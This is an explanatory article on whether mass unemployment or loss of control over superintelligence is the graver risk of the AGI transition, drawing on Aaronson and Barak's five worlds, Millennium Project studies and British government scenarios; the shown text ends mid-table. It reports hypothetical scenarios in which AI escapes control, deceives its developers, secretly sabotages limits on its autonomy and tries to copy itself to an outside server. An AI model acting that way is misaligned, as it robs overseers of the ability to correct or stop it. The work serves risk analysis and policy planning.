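# Mass unemployment and loss of control over superintelligence as rival risks of the transition to AGI

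## The two feared outcomes and the good outcome they are set against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. People who write about its arrival usually hope for a benign transition, in which people keep control of AI and share widely in its gains. They usually fear two other outcomes. One is mass unemployment, in which machines do the work and most people cannot earn a living. The other is loss of control, in which no one controls AI systems that are more capable than their makers. Writers disagree about which fear is more serious, and some doubt that the two are separate.

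*Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, arranges the possibilities as a decision tree. The first question is whether AI fizzles out. If it doesn't, the second is whether civilisation recognisably continues, and the third, in either case, is whether the result is good or bad. The answers lead to five worlds with joke names, in imitation of a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo on computational complexity.

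In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls, and AI does little more than replace some jobs and improve others. Aaronson and Barak compare this to nuclear power, which excited people at first but remains mostly unrealised decades later.

If AI keeps improving but remains a tool, civilisation continues, with two possible outcomes. In Futurama, AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and the gains reduce poverty and spread healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, much the same technology brings "massive job losses while enriching a tiny elite", extends surveillance, and removes an old protection against tyranny, people's ability to refuse orders.

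On the last branch, AI stops being a tool and acts on its own goals, improving itself without human data or hardware. Aaronson and Barak therefore liken it to an alien civilisation. In Singularia, the AI treats people kindly and supplies unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, it is hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out. The name comes from a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. AI systems in this world might pass for the docile tools of Futurama until they were ready to act.

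The tree puts the two fears on different branches, each paired with its own good outcome. One reader commented that the two camps of worriers cannot agree because one is arguing about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and the other about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse.

Job loss is hard to place in this scheme, because Singularia would presumably have even less paid work than AI-Dystopia. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a later talk to students, Aaronson describes a good future in which AI meets all material needs and people aren't needed to build or defend civilisation or to discover scientific truths. He grants that something would be lost, but says he would accept it "in a heartbeat" given the alternatives. This future differs from AI-Dystopia in who receives the proceeds. But his benevolent AI would also forbid people to build a rival that could overthrow it, so it is hard to say that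 people would keep control. Futurama fits the definition of a benign transition fairly well, while Singularia meets the condition that the gains are shared but is doubtful on control.

The standard objection to such trees is that they pick extreme cases and hide the mixtures between them. Aaronson and Barak concede much of this in the post itself. Impagliazzo's worlds corresponded to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, whereas the future of AI also depends on law, politics and discoveries not yet made. Humanity could end up in a mixture of worlds, or move from one to another. Daniel Paleka, commenting under the post, argued that choosing representative worlds that lie far apart makes the categories look well separated, when two nearly identical worlds, differing in one decision by one person, might end very differently. He also complained that a list of outcomes gives no guidance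 on what to do.

Aaronson suggested in the comments that the worlds are points on a continuum, with a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia amounting to Paperclipalypse. The reader he was answering partly agreed, saying that the two might feel much alike to people without power, but that preventing them would take completely different actions. That is a decent reason to keep the categories, but it doesn't account for cases that fall between them. Another commenter imagined companies that own one another in a loop, with no human shareholders, and keep accumulating assets. The tree has no obvious place for this scenario, in which people lose both income and control although no superintelligence is involved and nobody intended harm.

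### What the terms mean

Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice matters for jobs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment, defines it as a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

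Neither definition includes cost or requires physical ability. A system could score 100% and still cost more than employing a clerk to do the same work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. The most extreme predictions of unemployment are about Replacement AI, and AGI could arrive well before it.

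Other papers argue that the terms themselves are poorly defined. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families: those that list tasks, those that require learning that transfers to new tasks, those that list capabilities, and those that posit a single underlying mechanism. It finds each family incomplete, and it objects that the task lists count outputs but not costs, as an employer would. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so matching it cannot be a test of generality.

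Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One proposed route to it is automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that can run the entire AI research cycle without people "Recursive AI", and they think it could lead to superintelligence.

Mass unemployment is a lasting state in which a large share of people who want paid work cannot find it. Official statistics can miss it. The unemployment rate divides the people looking for work by all those who are working or looking. The labour force participation rate divides everyone working or looking by the whole adult population. Someone who gives up the search drops out of both counts, as a made-up economy of 100 adults shows:

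| Case | Working | Looking | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 4 | 6% | 64% |
| 20 people lose jobs and keep looking | 40 | 24 | 38% | 64% |
| 20 people lose jobs and give up | 40 | 4 | 9% | 44% |

Both of the lower rows show a loss of the same 20 jobs, but the headline figure looks catastrophic in only one of them. Labour displacement is an even broader term, covering all workers who lose tasks or jobs to machines, whether or not they find other work. A typist who is replaced by a machine and becomes a nurse has been displaced but is not unemployed.

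AI could also hurt workers who keep their jobs. Their wages might fall, or might hold steady while the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, shrinks. If wages make up 60 of a national income of 100, and income then doubles while total pay stays the same, the labour share drops from 60% to 30% even if nobody loses their job. Bengio and colleagues treat these possibilities separately. They report that some economists expect both wages and employment to fall if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks, and warn that adoption may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital. That shift could make a tiny elite very rich even if the unemployment rate did not change.

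Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that the European definition leaves open the possibility that people could regain control. They also found that writers disagree about how capable the AI must be, with some requiring superintelligence and others only a "sufficiently capable machine".

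Their remedy is to grade events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. Paperclipalypse falls in the strict category, though much of what legislators have in mind is presumably milder.

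Definitions of loss of control also differ on how quickly it happens. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces a shift from early safety writing, which treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or doesn't, to accounts in which it builds up through drift and dependency. The gradual version is called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI steadily replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Loss of control can also be active, where AI systems work around or against human oversight, or passive, where people hand over so many decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, that oversight stops being practical.

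Discussions of active loss of control usually mention misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend, but the two are distinct. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system perfectly aligned with its developers would stay controllable, and that sufficient safety measures might still keep a misaligned one under control. Passive loss of control can occur without a misaligned system.

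The broadest definition of loss of control overlaps most with the fear of mass unemployment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that most of the literature worries about losing control of the AI, when people care about outcomes such as a dependable food supply. According to the paper, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if AI is far below superintelligence and no AI gains control. By this definition, a worker whose skills no employer will buy has probably lost some control already. The definition is useful for thinking about dependence, but it makes asking which risk is worse close to meaningless, because much of the unemployment risk then counts as loss of control. Comparing the two risks requires the narrower definition, in which AI systems operate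 outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

Three kinds of study recur in this debate. A scenario is a coherent story of a possible future, not necessarily a likely one, that planners use to test their plans. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers policymakers five scenarios for this purpose. A Delphi study is a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. It can show where their opinions converge, though those opinions may be wrong. A probability forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date, so it can eventually be scored.

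### Four senses of "competing"

Two risks compete most plainly when they are mutually exclusive, so that one outcome rules out the other. The tree's worlds are mutually exclusive by construction, but the definitions allow a society to have both mass unemployment and AI that answers to nobody. The case of the companies that own each other in a loop comes close to such a society.

Risks can also compete for shares of probability. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters answering *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) divide their probability among the five worlds, so they can raise the probability of AI-Dystopia only by lowering that of another world. This rivalry comes from the format, which has no option for someone who expects mass joblessness followed by loss of control. If forecasters were asked about the two events separately, they could give both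 a high probability.

Medical statisticians use "competing risks" in a third sense, for events where one may happen first and prevent the other. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) distinguishes the classic case, in which either event prevents the other, from the "semi-competing" case, in which only one does. Death, for example, prevents a later infection, but an infected patient can still die. The AI risks look semi-competing, at least if loss of control is strict. Human extinction would end the labour market, but an AI takeover could still follow mass unemployment unless jobless voters stopped AI development first. Passive loss of control would not prevent mass unemployment, since people could keep losing jobs throughout it.

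An estimate of one outcome's probability will be too high if it ignores a rival outcome that could happen first and prevent it. Kim gives the example of 81 transplant patients. A method that ignores the rival event put their three-year risk of death from treatment at 58% and of relapse at 50%. These add up to 108%, even though Kim counts the two events as mutually exclusive and some patients were still alive and free of disease. The proper calculation gave 50% and 30%. Similarly, a forecast of mass unemployment by 2060 will be too high if it ignores any chance of an earlier catastrophe, though only slightly if that chance is small. The correction is harder to make for AI, because a hospital can count outcomes across many patients but there is only one transition to AGI.

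Finally, the risks may compete for attention and money, even if both are real and neither affects the other, because a regulator has limited staff. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators short of resources not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert effort from risks with stronger evidence. They add that some of the work serves more than one purpose, since testing an AI system's ability to persuade is also relevant to deliberate misuse. Aaronson and Barak argue instead that if Paperclipalypse is coming, any regulation short of the most draconian might be futile, so there is a case for concentrating on the other worlds however likely one thinks it is. Their argument depends on what regulation can achieve rather than on how probable or terrible the outcome would be.

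## The Millennium Project's scenarios, from jobs to control of AGI

The Millennium Project, a network of futurists led by Jerome Glenn, has studied both risks, one after the other. Its first large study of AI's effects was about jobs, and AI that escapes control came up mostly as a side story. Its second is almost entirely about control. Both studies used the same method and network of contributors.

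### How the network built its jobs study

Glenn and Theodore Gordon founded the Millennium Project in 1996. It works through "Nodes", local groups of people and organisations that recruit experts and run workshops in their own countries. *2050*, Daheim and Wintermann's report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes the stages of the jobs study, *Work/Technology 2050*. The team reviewed the literature and used it to write a Delphi questionnaire. They drafted three scenarios from the answers, sent them back to experts for comment, and revised them. Participants in national workshops then discussed the final versions and proposed what to do about them.

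The Millennium Project uses a "Real-Time Delphi", a survey that runs continuously online until a deadline instead of in the traditional rounds. In *Additional Reading*, a summary for the Association of Professional Futurists, Erwin counts nine of these surveys, with more than 450 participants from over 50 countries. Four were for building the scenarios and five for assessing policies. Thirty workshops in 20 countries contributed to a list of 93 actions for governments, businesses, unions, schools, scientists and artists. The panels that assessed the list suggested another 118.

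### Three versions of 2050

The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) contains the three stories, each told by a narrator looking back from 2050. In all of them the world has a workforce of 6 billion, divided as follows (in billions of people):

| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
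| Future Despair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| If Humans Were Free | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The hopeful and mixed scenarios differ less than their names suggest. In both, 4 billion people have a job or work for themselves, and a billion have neither a job nor a business. If everyone without a job or business were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be 17% in these two scenarios and 33% in Future Despair. The United States has not had a rate of 17% since the 1930s, yet the narrator of If Humans Were Free says the word "unemployment" has lost its meaning to the young. The billion without a job or business are "in transition to self-employment", and a basic income supports them while they look for something interesting to do.

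The narrators also use these figures to judge whether technology created more work than it destroyed. About 3 billion people had jobs in the early 21st century, so they count 4 billion employed or self-employed people as a success and 2 billion as a failure. The comparison is shaky because the workforce has grown since then and it is unclear whether the original 3 billion includes informal workers. If it does, even Future Despair, with its informal workers counted, has more people working than at the start of the century.

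The basic cause of joblessness in each scenario is that machines learn faster than people, make fewer mistakes and need no salary. In *It's Complicated*, a deep recession in 2021 and economic growth without new jobs make the 2020s difficult. Retraining helps until the mid-2030s, when AGI starts to learn new work faster than schools can teach it, and unemployment rises again. Many displaced workers then find work in synthetic biology or become self-employed. Unions and some technology entrepreneurs also persuade designers to build machines that assist workers instead of replacing them. Weak demand slows automation too, because people without an income cannot buy what the machines produce.

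In Future Despair, politicians are too busy fighting one another to prepare, and shareholders want quick savings on labour. Local production by robots and 3D printers eliminates the advantage of cheap labour in Asia and Africa, where export income falls while many young people are looking for work. Governments have no guaranteed income in place, so spending collapses, which deepens the slump and reduces spending further. By 2050 organised crime accounts for more than 15% of the world economy.

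Machines also replace workers in *If Humans Were Free*, but they lower the cost of living so much that governments can afford a basic income from the mid-2030s. The narrator lists where the money comes from, including 20% from closing tax havens, 12% from value-added tax and 11% from licensing and taxing robots. These shares come with no calculation, so there is little reason to trust their precision.

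All three scenarios mostly assume large-scale automation and differ in how governments respond to it. They are therefore useful for thinking about basic income or retraining, but they cannot show how likely that automation is.

### AI with its own goals in the jobs scenarios

AI that sets its own goals appears in every scenario, usually late. In *It's Complicated*, it starts with computer-game avatars, some of which develop their own goals by 2040 and cause "a few disasters". Volunteer hackers stop them and win the Nobel Peace Prize in 2048. Many people in the scenario still fear superintelligence.

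Future Despair repeats the episode in nearly the same words, but it ends much worse. AGIs have evolved beyond human control and live in cyberspace as a new species. AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and the international force set up to contain them has so far failed. This fits the definition of loss of control, but it takes up only a few paragraphs at the end, after unemployment, terrorism, cybercrime and climate change.

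Future Despair therefore combines mass unemployment with loss of control, a combination that has no branch of its own on Aaronson and Barak's tree. Neither outcome really causes the other in the story. AI escapes because many developers are rushing, leave out off-switches and barely cooperate. Unemployment becomes a catastrophe because nobody planned for it. Short-sighted politics and business cause both. If the world works this way, a sign that governments are mishandling one risk should make people more worried about the other, so a higher probability of one does not mean a lower probability of the other.

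In If Humans Were Free, a movement to stop AGI research fails, but it scares developers into working together on safety. The resulting superintelligence gets along well with humanity. People depend on it without fully understanding it, and the narrator compares this to depending on gravity and oxygen. The comparison is not very reassuring, because gravity, unlike a superintelligence, doesn't have goals. As in Aaronson and Barak's Singularia, it is doubtful that people are still in control.

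### The forecast of 24% unemployment

The project's best-known number comes from its first Delphi survey, which preceded the scenarios. Daheim and Wintermann report that the 298 experts who took part estimated, on average, that world unemployment would rise from about 6% to 11% in 2020 and 24% in 2050. Some expected 50% or even "nearly total unemployment".

The question was what percentage of the world "could be unemployed" if social, political and economic systems stayed the same while technology kept accelerating. So the 24% is an estimate of what might happen if nobody adapts, which is roughly the Future Despair scenario. The word "could" probably raised the answers too. "Percent of the world" might mean the workforce or the whole population, although Daheim and Wintermann treat the answers as ordinary unemployment rates.

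The panel was also poorly suited to a question about the whole world. The Nodes picked people they considered leading thinkers, and 70% of them came from Europe and North America. Africa and Asia, where most of the world's workers live, supplied 13% at most. Men outnumbered women four to one. North Americans expected 26% unemployment by 2050 and Europeans 21%, so a different mix of regions would have changed the headline figure.

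Daheim and Wintermann note that the better-informed participants gave higher estimates. People with more forecasting experience expected 27% unemployment by 2050, against 21% for those with less. People who knew more about AI and technology expected 14% by 2020, against an overall average of 11%. The International Labour Organization estimates that world unemployment was between 6% and 7% in 2020, in the middle of a pandemic, and back to about 5% by 2023. The panel's average for 2020 was therefore more than four percentage points too high, and the technology experts' estimate was even further off. This seems to weaken the case for trusting the higher estimates. A single date is a weak test, but a forecast for five years ahead should be much easier than one for 35.

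Daheim and Wintermann say they are looking for good questions, not safe predictions. Their participants agreed on the direction of change but disagreed about nearly everything else. For example, just under 60% thought a basic income would be very important or indispensable, while others thought it would make poverty worse.

### How the dates have held up

Some of the dates in the scenarios have passed. In Future Despair, average worldwide unemployment passes 15–20% in the early 2020s, about three times the actual rate. In It's Complicated, a recession occurs in 2021 because people did not learn the lessons of the 2008 financial crisis. The COVID-19 pandemic caused the actual recession in 2020, and 2021 was a year of recovery.

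Other guesses in the Millennium Project's scenarios were good. In "It's Complicated", narrow AI, meaning AI with limited purposes, becomes widespread around 2025. In "If Humans Were Free", the public starts to believe in the mid-2020s that AGI is coming and worries that superintelligence will follow too quickly. One camp tries to stop the research, and another tries to show that AGI can be ethical. By 2023, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

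Wrong dates do not refute the scenarios, but joblessness has come later than they described, and AGI may come sooner. All three put AGI in the 2030s, whereas The Millennium Project (2026) warns that AI systems more capable than people may exist "within the next few years".

In the 2050 scenarios, unemployment becomes serious in the 2020s, AGI arrives in the 2030s and AI starts to choose its own goals around 2040. Societies therefore have a decade or more of labour-market trouble before they face loss of control. If AI's abilities grow faster than its effects on employment, the control problem could come first, and mass unemployment would not give early warning of it.

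### From jobs to control

The Millennium Project then began a second three-year study, on how to govern the change from narrow AI to AGI. For the first phase, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), it put 22 questions to 55 experts and "thought leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The questions cover values, treaties, arms races, organised crime and whether AGI should have rights, but none mentions jobs.

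Asked about the most serious outcomes of bad governance, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised human survival first and then the displacement of people from their economic roles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, listed 17 reasons why AGI is a worse problem than nuclear weapons. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington took nearly the opposite view. He thinks the neglected danger is incompetent AI that already makes bad decisions about people, and that the solution is to make AI more intelligent.

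According to slides from The Millennium Project (2023), the team interviewed only about 25 of the 55 experts and "documented another 30", whose views it collected from public statements. Those who replied chose which questions to answer. Two of the 55 came from the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund this phase. The answers still have value, but counting how many of the 55 held a given view would not be a sound way to measure expert opinion.

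The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi at the end of 2023. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible rules and five governance models. The original results, The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), show less participation. Of the 338 people who signed in, only 229 answered anything, and between 179 and 190 rated each governance model.

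Participants scored each rule out of ten, and the published figure is the share who gave it a nine or a ten. The most popular rule, with 75%, is that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch or otherwise prevent people from intervening. The rule that an AGI must always identify itself as AI got 74%. Respect for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics got 60%, although one participant objected that Asimov's own stories make fun of how badly the laws work. Monitoring for early signs of superintelligence got 59%.

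There was much less agreement about who should enforce any of this. These are the shares of participants who expected each model's effectiveness to be high or very high:

| Governance model | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some functions with existing UN and trade bodies | 47% |
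| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

The panel rated two nearly opposite policies three points apart: putting the best chips in a few supervised centres, and letting AGI emerge from a network that nobody owns. Fewer than 200 people voted on each, so the difference is no basis for choosing between them.

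The panel's percentages cannot establish what experts in general believe, let alone what will happen. The project's nodes and other contacts recruited the participants, who included Russell and other AI researchers, but also two science-fiction authors, a planetarium employee, five people from one Spanish company, and Glenn and Gordon. Only 3% of participants came from Africa. Participants could also read one another's comments before settling on an answer, so the 229 participants did not answer independently.

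The panel's comments are more valuable than its scores because they can raise objections that the organisers missed, and those objections can be judged on their merits regardless of whom the Nodes invited. One participant pointed out that abruptly shutting down an AGI could be destructive, and that attackers might trigger the off-switch on purpose. This is a problem for the kind of rule the panel favoured most. Another participant argued that supervising the most powerful chips would fail because ordinary computers keep getting better.

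For the third phase, Glenn, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, Jose Cordeiro and Ben Goertzel wrote scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project published them in August 2026 with the results of the first two phases. Its announcement of the phase lists posts in the network for all five except Goertzel. He runs SingularityNET, a decentralised AI network that the second-phase survey used as its example of AGI that nobody owns. The five clearly know the subject, but they are insiders, and Goertzel has a stake in the decentralised answer. The range from failure to success was planned from the start, so it isn't evidence about which outcome is more likely.

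The study has still had influence. According to the Millennium Project, the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel's members included Russell, Tallinn and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, all among the original 55. Agreement between the UN panel and the Delphi study should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

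The Millennium Project's plans still include jobs. Its *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* proposes a third study that would build on the other two and look at AGI's effects on society "beyond unemployment".

### Glenn's argument about initial conditions

The second study's central idea is Glenn's claim that the "initial conditions" of AGI will decide what superintelligence becomes. The idea already appears in Future Despair, where AGI goes wrong partly because few developers cooperated on good initial conditions. Glenn sets it out in full in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*.

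The argument depends on Glenn's definitions. An AGI can solve new problems and rewrite its own code, but people set its goals. It becomes a superintelligence when it sets its own goals, independently of human awareness or understanding. The usual definition of superintelligence is only about ability. By Glenn's definition, a superintelligence is out of human control from the start, and the only open question is whether it treats people well.

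If people cannot steer a superintelligence, they can influence it only while it is still an AGI. Glenn therefore wants governments to agree in advance on the conditions an AGI must meet. His examples include continuous audits, an off-switch that the AGI cannot disable, human supervision whenever it copies itself, and logs that let investigators reconstruct a bad decision. A treaty to enforce such conditions could take ten to twenty years or more, and some experts expect AGI within that time, so he concludes that work must start now.

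Glenn's proposal is weakest at the step from AGI to superintelligence. It needs the conditions to survive while the system rewrites itself, and it isn't obvious why they would. Glenn sees part of the problem, so he wants audits to run continuously instead of once a year. But auditors can hardly follow a system whose goals are, by definition, beyond human awareness. His list also says developers should explain how an AGI can be more intelligent than people without being more powerful, which is an unsolved problem.

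In Glenn's worst case, superintelligence emerges unnoticed from the interaction of many AGIs, the internet and connected devices. Good initial conditions in most AGIs might then achieve little if a few developers ignored the rules. Glenn proposes authorising Interpol to freeze any unlicensed AGI. That requires nearly every country to cooperate, and only 29% of the project's panel gave the highest rating to the embedded auditing software that would help to detect violations.

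Several of the experts in the Millennium Project's first phase were unconvinced by the concept of initial conditions. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram remarked that initial conditions are not enough to predict an outcome with certainty. Vint Cerf of Google thought "rules" or "guardrails" might be clearer terms. Goertzel expects an AI's character to depend on its motivational system and the work it does. He thinks an AI that develops while teaching children and helping doctors is more likely to turn out well than one that develops while spying and trading. He cares more about who controls AGI than about a list of ethical principles.

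Glenn says in some places that the initial conditions "will determine" whether superintelligence benefits humanity, and in another that they will "determine or at least influence" it. The weaker claim is hard to dispute, since later systems will surely inherit something from earlier ones. But only something like the stronger claim supports his 2026 warning that there "may be no second chance".

The stronger claim also requires AGI to have a fairly sharp beginning, and some of the people Glenn consulted do not expect one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to release less powerful systems first and learn from each, so that there is more than one chance to get it right. Lambert Hogenhout, who works on data and technology at the UN Secretariat, expects AGI to arrive almost unnoticed, because people will keep changing their minds about what counts as AGI. If Hogenhout is right, there will be no single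 moment to set the initial conditions, and the ability to correct mistakes as they arise will matter more than the list agreed beforehand. If AGI instead rewrites itself into a superintelligence within days, Glenn is right about the urgency, but his conditions would have to hold through changes that nobody has time to check.

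## Scenarios from governments and research groups

The Millennium Project studied jobs first and control of AI later, but Britain's Government Office for Science covered both in one set of scenarios. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of the year 2030 and scores each on measures that include how well people control AI and how many workers AI displaces. The scores show which combinations of the two risks the writers considered and which they left out.

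The office advises ministers, and it worked with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Officials use the scenarios to check whether a policy would still work if AI develops unexpectedly. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they leave out any British government response to AI so that each department can test its own policies against them. This omission probably makes the bad outcomes look worse than they would be, since a real government would respond to a surge in unemployment.

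### How the British government built its scenarios

The method starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have the best systems, how secure those systems are, how widely people adopt them, how many workers they displace, and how well governments cooperate. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. A 1 is the lowest outcome the office finds plausible by 2030 and a 5 is the highest, so even a 1 for capability means AI well ahead of the systems of early 2026.

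The security score covers both whether AI stays under control and how much harm criminals and hostile states do with it. A low score could therefore come from crime alone, so readers need the scenario's narrative to tell whether people have lost control of AI.

The Government Office for Science now scores labour displacement separately. The previous edition counted it as part of adoption, but the office split the two after comments from reviewers, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to jobs. The score runs from 1, where AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles, to 5, where it mostly replaces them and creates few.

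The scenarios are based on a 2023 exercise with more than 70 experts. The 2023 version used five uncertainties, and combining the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For 2026 the team rewrote all the stories, kept many of the themes and added one scenario, Augmented Growth.

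| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Security (5 is safest) | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

### The same AI with and without mass job losses

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe AI's abilities in nearly identical words. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by about 2030 and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. The rise in displacement from 2 to 4 must therefore come from something other than AI's abilities.

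In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power limits how much work companies can automate, and laws and social expectations keep people in charge of most tasks. Most companies use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. Workers who use it become more productive, and their real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. Their extra spending creates demand for work that AI hardly affects, such as hospitality and construction, and overall unemployment stays stable.

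Security improves because dangerous incidents push allied governments to agree on safety standards, and because developers learn to check, at least partly, how their systems reason. This scenario is the closest in the set to a benign transition, but some less skilled jobs still become more demanding and less rewarding, and many workers struggle whenever the systems fail.

In Transformation Economy, AI is much cheaper, and replacing a worker with it costs substantially less than employing a person. Companies that are quick to adopt AI threaten the rest, which accept legal risks to keep up. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely.

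New jobs do appear, but they require dexterity, physical presence or human contact, or the law reserves them for people. Employers in many sectors still want experienced experts but have almost stopped hiring beginners, so a junior analyst who loses a desk job has few others to apply for. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, often with lower pay and less security. People with less money buy less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI should have brought and presumably makes new jobs even scarcer. Much of the profit goes abroad, mainly to two American companies. Tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises.

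The Government Office for Science shows no calculation behind the figure of one half, so it is best read as an assumption. The figure still allows a rough estimate of how many workers AI would displace. The scenario puts unemployment at "recession-era levels", and British unemployment peaked at a little over 8% after the 2008 financial crisis and at almost 12% in 1984. If unemployment rose from 5% to 10% and half of the displaced workers had found new jobs, about one worker in ten would have lost a job to AI.

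That would be a terrible slump, but far from a world in which most people cannot earn a living. It is also less than half the 24% world unemployment that the Millennium Project's panel expected by 2050 if institutions did not adapt. Even Take-Off, which has the maximum score for displacement, only has unemployment "above recession levels". This is partly because the date is so early that companies have had at most a year or two to use the new systems. In the office's outlook to 2040, unemployment keeps rising in both scenarios unless governments intervene, and robots start to threaten physical work.

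### How AI comes to hide its goals in Take-Off

Take-Off begins with automated AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, and China is close behind. Each side believes even a small lead could be decisive, so both give safety low priority.

In the story, the leading system accidentally picked up goals of resisting control and gaining influence during training. The Government Office for Science doesn't explain how in the story itself, but outlines possible mechanisms in an annex. Developers train AI partly by rewarding results, and a system can learn harmful ways of getting the reward. Some researchers also expect AI to seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any final goal.

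The developers don't find out because the system deceives them. Incidents look isolated, repairs seem to work, and its reasoning has become too opaque to check. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials are in an arms race and reluctant to stop. By 2030 it controls critical systems.

No catastrophe has happened by that point. The office covers that possibility, including a threat to human existence, in its outlook to 2040. Even so, this probably already counts as loss of control, because people who do not know they have lost control of a system have no clear way to regain it.

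Job losses in Take-Off follow the same course as in Transformation Economy, and half of those who lose their jobs again find new work, but the economy booms. Owners of assets spend heavily on luxuries and invest in more AI, which more than makes up for what the unemployed no longer buy. Growth reaches the rates of the post-war boom while millions are out of work. People still sign off on big decisions, but they almost always approve AI recommendations they barely understand, which gives the AI system more room to pursue its own goals.

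### Why severe misalignment comes only with mass displacement

Transformation Economy has mass displacement without severe misalignment, but none of the five scenarios has severe misalignment without mass displacement. The only scenario that scores 1 for security is also the only one that scores 5 for displacement. If this pattern held in the real world, a healthy labour market would be a sign that AI was still under control.

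The Government Office for Science argues in its annex that secure AI should replace more workers, because employers give more autonomy to systems they trust, while insecure AI will need more supervision and displace fewer people. But in the same annex, the office expects AI to reach human level, at least in dangerous fields such as hacking, before anyone has a robust way to align it. The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have AI of roughly human level, with security scores of 5 and 4 respectively, so they require safety research to go better than the office expects.

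Of the scenarios, Take-Off has the least secure AI, which also displaces the most workers. This is still consistent with the argument about trust, because employers and officials trust the AI while it hides its misalignment. Displacement depends on how safe AI appears to be, and in this scenario it appears much safer than it actually is, which is what the security score measures.

There is less to be said for the rule that severe misalignment comes only with mass displacement. The previous edition broke it. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) dates from 2023, when officials prepared it quickly for a summit on AI safety, and came out in April 2025. It had no score for displacement, but it kept the two fears in separate worlds:

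| Scenario in the earlier edition | Capability | Use | Safety | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 5 | Automation enriches businesses and provokes a public backlash |
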